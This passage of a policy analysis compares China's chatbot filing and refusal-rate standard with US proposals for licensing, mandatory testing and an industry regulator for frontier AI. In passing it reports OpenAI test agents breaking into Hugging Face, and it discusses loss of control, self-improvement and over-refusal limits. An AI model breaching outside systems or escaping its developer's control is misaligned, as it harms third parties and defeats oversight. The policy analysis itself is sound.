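5. The company builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer. Assessors draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

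With the minimum samples, the chatbot could give up to 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It would have to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions and could refuse at most 15 of the 300 permitted ones.

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics. The questions it should answer include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot would fail if it consistently avoided questions such as how the National People's Congress works, or if it answered them with opinions the government rejects.

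The 90% rule applies to the model's raw output, so a company can't meet it by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. It has to train the model to give acceptable ones. The standard's main text sets the 5% and 90% limits, but the other pass marks and the sample sizes come from an appendix of reference methods, so officials may have some room to accept a different procedure.

Officials also do some checking themselves. Under Article 19, a company must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in July 2024 that officials had come to its office for the audit.

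Under the standard, a company should repeat the assessment in-house after an important update. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one service's filing, although developers update their models frequently. Some may file a new version as a new service, but many updates probably never reach the regulator.

### What the questions are about

The standard sorts the 31 risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk. The groups with the highest minimum totals receive the most emphasis.

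| Group | Examples | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography, false information | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | By ethnicity, belief, sex, age or occupation | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health | 7 | 140 |
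| Failings in sensitive services | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers about medicine or finance | 2 | 40 |

Three-quarters of these 1,130 questions concern the first two groups. The company chooses how to distribute the remaining 870 or more. Both refusal banks also focus on political and social subjects.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of a draft companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that "safety" here includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. In this sense, a chatbot that gave a frank account of the 1989 Tiananmen protests would be unsafe.

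The standard's list of 31 risks does not include help with cyber attacks, help with biological weapons or loss of human control over a model. An assessor could ask about explosives or pathogens under terrorism, national security or danger to health, but the standard does not require it. To protect the service from attackers, the standard says companies should check their models for hidden backdoors, monitor for malicious inputs and separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers. It does not require anyone to measure how well the model could attack others.

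The Chinese standard has no pass mark for resisting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, so a model could meet it even if its safeguards were as easy to bypass as those of the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested in 2025.

### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks in other documents

Chinese officials do know about these dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which experts published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025, warns about loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is not binding and sets no test that a model must pass before release. The following month, legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports AI development and calls for work on ethics and for risk monitoring and assessment, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a law-firm review of the year.

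According to the same review, most network operators have had since 2025 to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial CAC within four hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most reports. The Chinese rule covers cybersecurity incidents in general, so it is unclear whether a developer whose agent broke into another company's network would have to report it, or whether only the victim would.

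A separate guide for generative AI services recommends reporting a serious event immediately if it happens five times in 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could harm society. Its examples are large data leaks and output that seriously violates socialist core values.

Ethics rules come closest to covering research. Ten government departments issued measures on AI ethics in spring 2026, according to Han Kun (汉坤, 2026). Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee to review it, and some high-risk projects also need expert review. The August 2025 draft listed research on highly autonomous decision-making systems among the projects needing expert review. The measures provide a real check on research, which the chatbot filing does not cover, but the developer appoints the committee that does the first review.

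### Research models and published weights

A developer can train a model of any size and use it internally indefinitely without filing it. It can also sell the model abroad without filing, because the Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. If the summer's breaches had involved a Chinese developer's internal test, the filing regime would not have given officials a chance to examine the agents beforehand.

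The Measures do not mention published weights. They regulate services, including those offered through an API, and downloadable weights do not clearly count as a service. On the most natural reading, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish weights, must file for their chatbots in China but not for the downloads. This is a large gap if the concern is dangerous capability. It matters less for the CAC's main purpose, because a company that used the weights to run a public chatbot in China would still have to deal with the CAC.

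The test can still affect what foreigners download. The model itself has to give acceptable answers, so a developer that trains one model for both its Chinese service and its open release will publish weights with political limits already trained in. People with the right skills can remove those limits with further training.

### Companion chatbots since July 2026

On 15 July 2026 China added rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains each article. The rules exclude customer service, work assistants, education and research, unless the service involves continuing emotional interaction. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* points out that a work assistant that remembered an employee's moods between conversations might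 therefore be covered.

The company must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how the service handles users in crisis, protects children and elderly people, and processes training data. Lawyers writing for Mondaq interpret this assessment as separate from, and additional to, the one for the model filing. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings before listing it.

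Companies may not offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services. When users show signs of dependence, the service must remind them that they are talking to an AI, and it must display their usage time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user appears suicidal, the company must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact.

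The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but officials can also order a company to stop the service. According to Mondaq, the companies behind several leading apps announced before the deadline that they would shut down their custom agents, and some moved them to separate apps. Within three months of publication, the rules had changed products on the market.

### A filing or a licence

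On paper, a filing is not a licence. Under the 2022 algorithm rules, a company can file up to ten working days after launching its service, and the CAC has 30 working days to accept a complete application. Article 23 of the Interim Measures covers administrative permits separately, as something other laws may require.

In practice, companies wait for official clearance before releasing a chatbot to the general public. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the public only on 31 August, after officials had cleared it. Several competitors launched theirs the same day. The employee who described the audit to the Financial Times said that the company had failed at its first attempt, for reasons it did not fully understand, and that the process took months. The CAC does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how common such failures are.

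Enforcement also supports the view that a filing works as a licence. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign whose first stage targeted unfiled models, among other things. By June, platforms guided by its Shanghai office had removed more than 2,700 agents for breaking the rules, according to Mondaq, though not all for lack of a filing. If a company refuses to correct a violation, regulators can order it to suspend its service. Apps already on the market must display the name and filing number of the model they use, which makes unfiled products easy to spot.

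However, the filing requirement does not seem to have held back China's leading developers. Mondaq describes rapid progress in 2025 at DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, with some results close to or at the best international level. The regulator is also completing filings faster, with 497 in the first ten months of 2026 compared with 446 in the whole of 2025. The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 it had reached 1,245, along with 955 locally registered applications, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals count services and do not equal the number of models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes.

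A list of successful applicants doesn't show how long they waited, what they removed from their products or which other applicants gave up. Developers have progressed quickly, but they might have moved faster without the rules. In its note on the final standard, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter measures when competition is fierce and companies replace their models so quickly.

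Both views can be right, because they concern different stages. The CAC decides whether a company may release a chatbot to the Chinese public. The company loses domestic customers during a months-long delay, but it can still train its next model, use it internally and sell it abroad.

Chinese officials could turn this system into a test of dangerous capabilities more easily than most governments could build one. They already have a mandatory procedure, a question bank that companies update every month and a regulator that has refused applicants. They could add questions on hacking or pathogens by revising the standard, but they would have to change the Measures themselves to test models before developers use them internally or publish their weights.

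## Proposals for licensing, mandatory tests or an industry regulator

Chinese developers wait for official clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. American proposals for stronger oversight differ mainly in whether a developer must wait for an agency's approval, as under a licence, or can proceed unless an agency objects, as under mandatory testing with a power to block. A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that a public agency supervises, could apply either rule.

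### A licence modelled on drug approval

Drug law makes a company prove its case in stages. Testing on people may begin 30 days after the company applies to the FDA, unless the agency objects. Trials usually grow from a few dozen volunteers to several hundred patients and then to thousands, so earlier results have reduced the risk before larger groups take it on. A comparable licence for frontier models might work like this:

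1. Before a large training run, the developer shows the agency its tests of smaller models, its forecast of what the new model will be able to do, and its defences against theft of the weights.
2. After training, a few dozen employees use the model on isolated computers while testers look for dangerous abilities.
3. If the agency agrees, several hundred vetted customers use the model under close monitoring.
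4. The agency licenses general release, on condition that the developer reports incidents and submits significant changes for review.

*Safe before Sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that developers should have to show a regulator that a foundation model is safe enough before it reaches the market, with scrutiny continuing afterwards. The comparison with drugs supports this proposal in several respects. Customers can't judge a model's safety any better than a pill's, and the company that knows most about the product also profits from selling it. Checking models before release also matters because published weights can't be recalled. Authority over the experimental stage would also have covered the test from which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

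Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, is more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier models badly. The regulated product is hard to define, since a developer, a cloud company and an app maker may each change how the model behaves. The possible harms are poorly understood and can reach people who never used the product. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval permanently, and they think better testing methods and experience with lighter regulation could remove some of the obstacles.

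Much of the difficulty in applying FDA-style approval to general-purpose AI models is that they have no specific intended use. The FDA can approve a toxic cancer drug because it weighs the side effects against longer survival in the same patients. A general-purpose model might help a million programmers and one poisoner, and medicine has no formula for weighing that benefit against that harm. Drug trials also define success by endpoints, such as a fall in blood pressure. Nobody has agreed on an equivalent for a model that writes poems, repairs software and answers questions about viruses.

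Even a clear endpoint can take many tests to measure. Suppose the agency wanted 95% confidence that an agent breaks into outside systems in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. Testers would need about 30,000 tasks without a single break-in, according to the "rule of three", which divides three by the tolerated rate. The tasks would have to resemble real work, and the result would hold only for the version tested. If the developer retrained the model, the agency would have to decide how much of the evidence still applied.

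Delay is therefore a serious objection to a licence. The FDA aims to decide on a standard new-drug application within ten months, after an initial check of about two months. On that timetable, if OpenAI had applied on 9 July 2026, the day it made GPT-5.6 generally available, it could have expected an answer in July 2027. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra just eight weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available. An AI agency could work to a shorter deadline, or applications could be approved by default. Until Congress changed the law in 1962, a drug application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Under the same rule, an understaffed AI agency might let a dangerous model through because nobody had finished reviewing the application.

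A licence would probably also face a free-speech challenge. American courts have treated source code as protected speech, and they distrust rules that require permission to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case there. If judges applied that reasoning to published weights or a chatbot's answers, they would object first to putting the burden of proof on the developer, which is the central feature of an FDA-style licence. The government would reply that it was regulating what a model can do, such as shutting down a hospital's network, not the opinions it expresses. That reply is more convincing for a licence limited to hacking, weapons and loss of control than for one that also covers misinformation.

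### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different design on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation to slow it. In an earlier essay, in June, Amodei had explained why Anthropic first backed laws that only required transparency. Rules written too early might have missed the real dangers, and disclosure would supply evidence for better ones. He now thinks Congress should legislate on five principles:

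1. Developers assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when their own staff start using it, as well as at release. They publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency, or testers that it licenses, examine frontier models for dangers involving biology, cyber attacks, loss of control and other threats to national security.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
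4. Developers wait before they use a much more capable model to improve future models.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that cross them without adequate safeguards.

Under Amodei's proposal, officials could stop a model's training, internal use or release if they found an unacceptable risk to the public. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he also wants a defined administrative process, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had complained of such decisions when the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that Amodei also suggests testing a company's defences by having auditors stage cyber attacks to find out whether someone could steal the weights.

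The fifth principle comes close to a licence for the most capable models, because a developer whose model passed a capability threshold would need the required safeguards in place before going further. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power and names CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as a suitable agency, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A cap would restrict a developer with excellent safeguards as much as a careless one, and it would miss progress that comes from more efficient training. A capability threshold avoids both problems, but officials would have to measure abilities and safeguards reliably, which is much harder than counting chips.

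The waiting period targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successors without human involvement. A new model could not help build its successor for an initial period of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Researchers would use the time to study the model. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, during which the model may still do security and safety research.

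To enforce this rule, inspectors would have to decide what counts as improving a future model. An engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in software that the company uses both to serve customers and to train models. Safety research is just as hard to classify, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The embedded evaluators could see such cases as they arose, so the fourth principle depends heavily on the third.

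### Altman and Brockman's thresholds

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to understand or control even a perfectly aligned system. They want developers to have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

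This resembles Amodei's fifth principle and, read literally, puts the burden of proof on the developer. But Altman and Brockman offer their ideas as a starting point for shared safety standards, and they name no law, regulator or power to block. If nobody else judges the demonstration, OpenAI could decide for itself that it had passed, as it already does under its Preparedness Framework. Of the two proposals, only Amodei's could be turned into a bill without Congress first settling who enforces it.

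### Who would test, and who could afford it

Testing achieves little if nobody has to act on the results. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports Amodei's principles but notes that the major developers already test their models and bring in outsiders. He also expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. The power to block a model can force developers to act on test results, if officials are prepared to use it. Uninformative reports are harder to address, because a regulator that knows less than the developer may not notice what a report leaves out.

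The shortage of public expertise is therefore a central objection. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, argues that people outside frontier companies can't do the work, and that the existing evaluators have close personal and financial ties to Anthropic. If so, Amodei's proposed law would put Anthropic's associates in charge of overseeing its competitors. The site offers little evidence for its assumption that these ties would determine the evaluators' verdicts, but the small pool of qualified people is a real problem, and one that the EU's AI Office also faces.

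The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, since safety claims currently rest on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators in its June policy framework, so that developers could not pick a lenient one. AI developers could also pay fees to fund oversight, as drug companies do when they pay the FDA more than $4 million for a full application. If five developers each paid $40 million a year, CAISSI would have 20 times its present budget and could compete for staff. But the fees would make the agency dependent on the developers unless Congress fixed them in advance and the agency received the same amount whatever it decided.

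The cost of compliance also favours large companies. A programme costing $20 million would take 4% of revenue from a developer with $500 million in sales, and 0.1% from one with $20 billion. Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or mainly to frontier companies. Hot Air published the response that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, about 1% of what today's leading models use and a tenth of California's threshold. However, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's June framework, a developer also needed annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. If a law kept that condition, a start-up could exceed 10^25 operations and remain exempt.

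The objection with the most influence in Washington is foreign competition. Hot Air points to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model published on 4 November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which scored within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Chinese companies would not admit American evaluators, so a waiting period would slow only American companies. In reply, Amodei proposes slowing China by other means. He would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres, protect model weights better and crack down on distillation, which is training a model on a rival's answers.

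One index is weak evidence of parity, and thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Still, the reply is incomplete, because export controls can slow the training of the next Chinese model but can't remove one whose weights are already public. The effect of a delay also depends on its length. In The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei himself calls six weeks "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore matter even if China were a year behind.

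### The bill Anthropic gave to Congress

Anthropic had privately circulated a much more cautious draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The bill would require tests, safety plans and incident reports, and evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer. According to Baker Botts, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to halt the model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

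No leading developer has disclosed an incident that caused damage on that scale. An official who wanted to act on the Hugging Face breach would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was likely to follow soon. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that many safety advocates agreed and that Anthropic promised revisions.

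There is a case for requiring a judge's approval. A court would have made Commerce show its evidence against Fable 5 in June, and the requirement would protect a developer from an administration that disliked its politics. Judges can also issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. The high threshold for acting is harder to defend, because a regulator that must wait until a catastrophe is near has little time to prevent it.

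Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for a power that would cover models even if they pose no imminent danger. He also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed, whereas the draft would override some state laws. His essay therefore seems partly a response to the backlash. The revised bill will show how much of the essay Anthropic is willing to put into legal language.

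### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry regulator in a summer 2026 essay, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerages, inspects them and can fine or expel them. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

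FINRA's authority rests on public law. Almost every brokerage that deals with the public must join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects the organisation and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably can't hold such power unsupervised. Members fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, and through charges for services such as registering brokers.

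An AI version of FINRA would need most of the same legal arrangements. Congress would have to write safety duties for the body to enforce, as it wrote the securities laws that FINRA enforces. Congress would also have to require frontier developers to join, because otherwise a company could resign to avoid a penalty. A public agency with its own experts would have to approve the rules and hear appeals, and no American agency now has both the expertise and the legal authority to do this. The White House accord has none of these elements.

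Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is a particular danger for an AI industry body. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, but an AI body might have six, and if fees followed revenue, two or three of them would pay most of its budget. The members would also be direct competitors with an interest in the results of one another's tests. FINRA's board has more public than industry members, and an AI body could do the same. But Better Markets, a group cited by Ramzanali and Lenhart, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight, and expects an AI version without such oversight to be weaker still.

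David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, attacks the proposal from the other side. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August calling the word "self" in self-regulatory a "total fig leaf". He thinks the proposal amounts to a new government regulator that would approve models before release, which he compares to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that it would slow American companies badly and let China win.

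Sacks is right that a FINRA-style regulator with real powers is a form of government regulation, and Ramzanali and Lenhart would agree. His argument about a queue is less convincing. If six developers each submitted four models a year, the regulator would have 24 reviews to do, or about one every two weeks. Delays would depend more on the length of each review than on the number of companies waiting.

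### A new agency in place of presidential deals

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with a wider remit than frontier safety. It would enforce safety testing and transparency, encourage competition and protect personal data. They reason that developers train models on data from the web and from data brokers, rent computers from a few cloud companies, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. They write that a law for a handful of frontier developers may be necessary now but would not address those markets.

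The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman describe "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rule-making. The Fable 5 affair illustrates all three complaints, because the letter was unpublished, there was no court ruling, and the next administration could change the terms.

Defenders of such deals can argue that they are quick to make, whereas building an agency would take years. A bill that combines AI safety with competition and privacy would also give opponents in all three fields a reason to resist it. A new agency could still face presidential pressure. President Trump removed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has had its own statute since 1914. But a statute would at least require officials to publish their rules and give reasons that a court could examine. Congress could start with a narrow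 testing law and move the testing into a broader agency later.

### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, said AI would be a top priority, according to Stanton. Bills that the present Congress does not pass lapse when it ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

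The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has supporters in both parties, and Hashim judges it much stronger than Anthropic's draft. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their ban would remove the need to decide which safeguards are good enough, but it would require a legal definition of a system that nobody has built and a way to recognise one during training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan has so far found little support outside his own company.

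The president can veto any of these bills, and an override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate. Wiblin, who campaigns for stricter rules, concedes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that supporters do not quite have the votes for an override. The measures with the clearest route to passage in 2026 are three export-control bills on chips, all of which Amodei supports. Negotiators are trying to attach them to defence legislation that must pass before the end of the year.

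California may act before Congress does. Governor Gavin Newsom has recommended that the state gain power to order a model shut down in an emergency, put major developers under continuous independent evaluation and require off-switches that their models can't disable. The state could also cap the computing power a company uses for AI research done by AI systems, which would slow self-improvement more directly than Amodei's waiting period. Legislators return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan. Wiblin hears that Congress is very unlikely to override state AI laws before January, and considers a lawsuit the greater threat.
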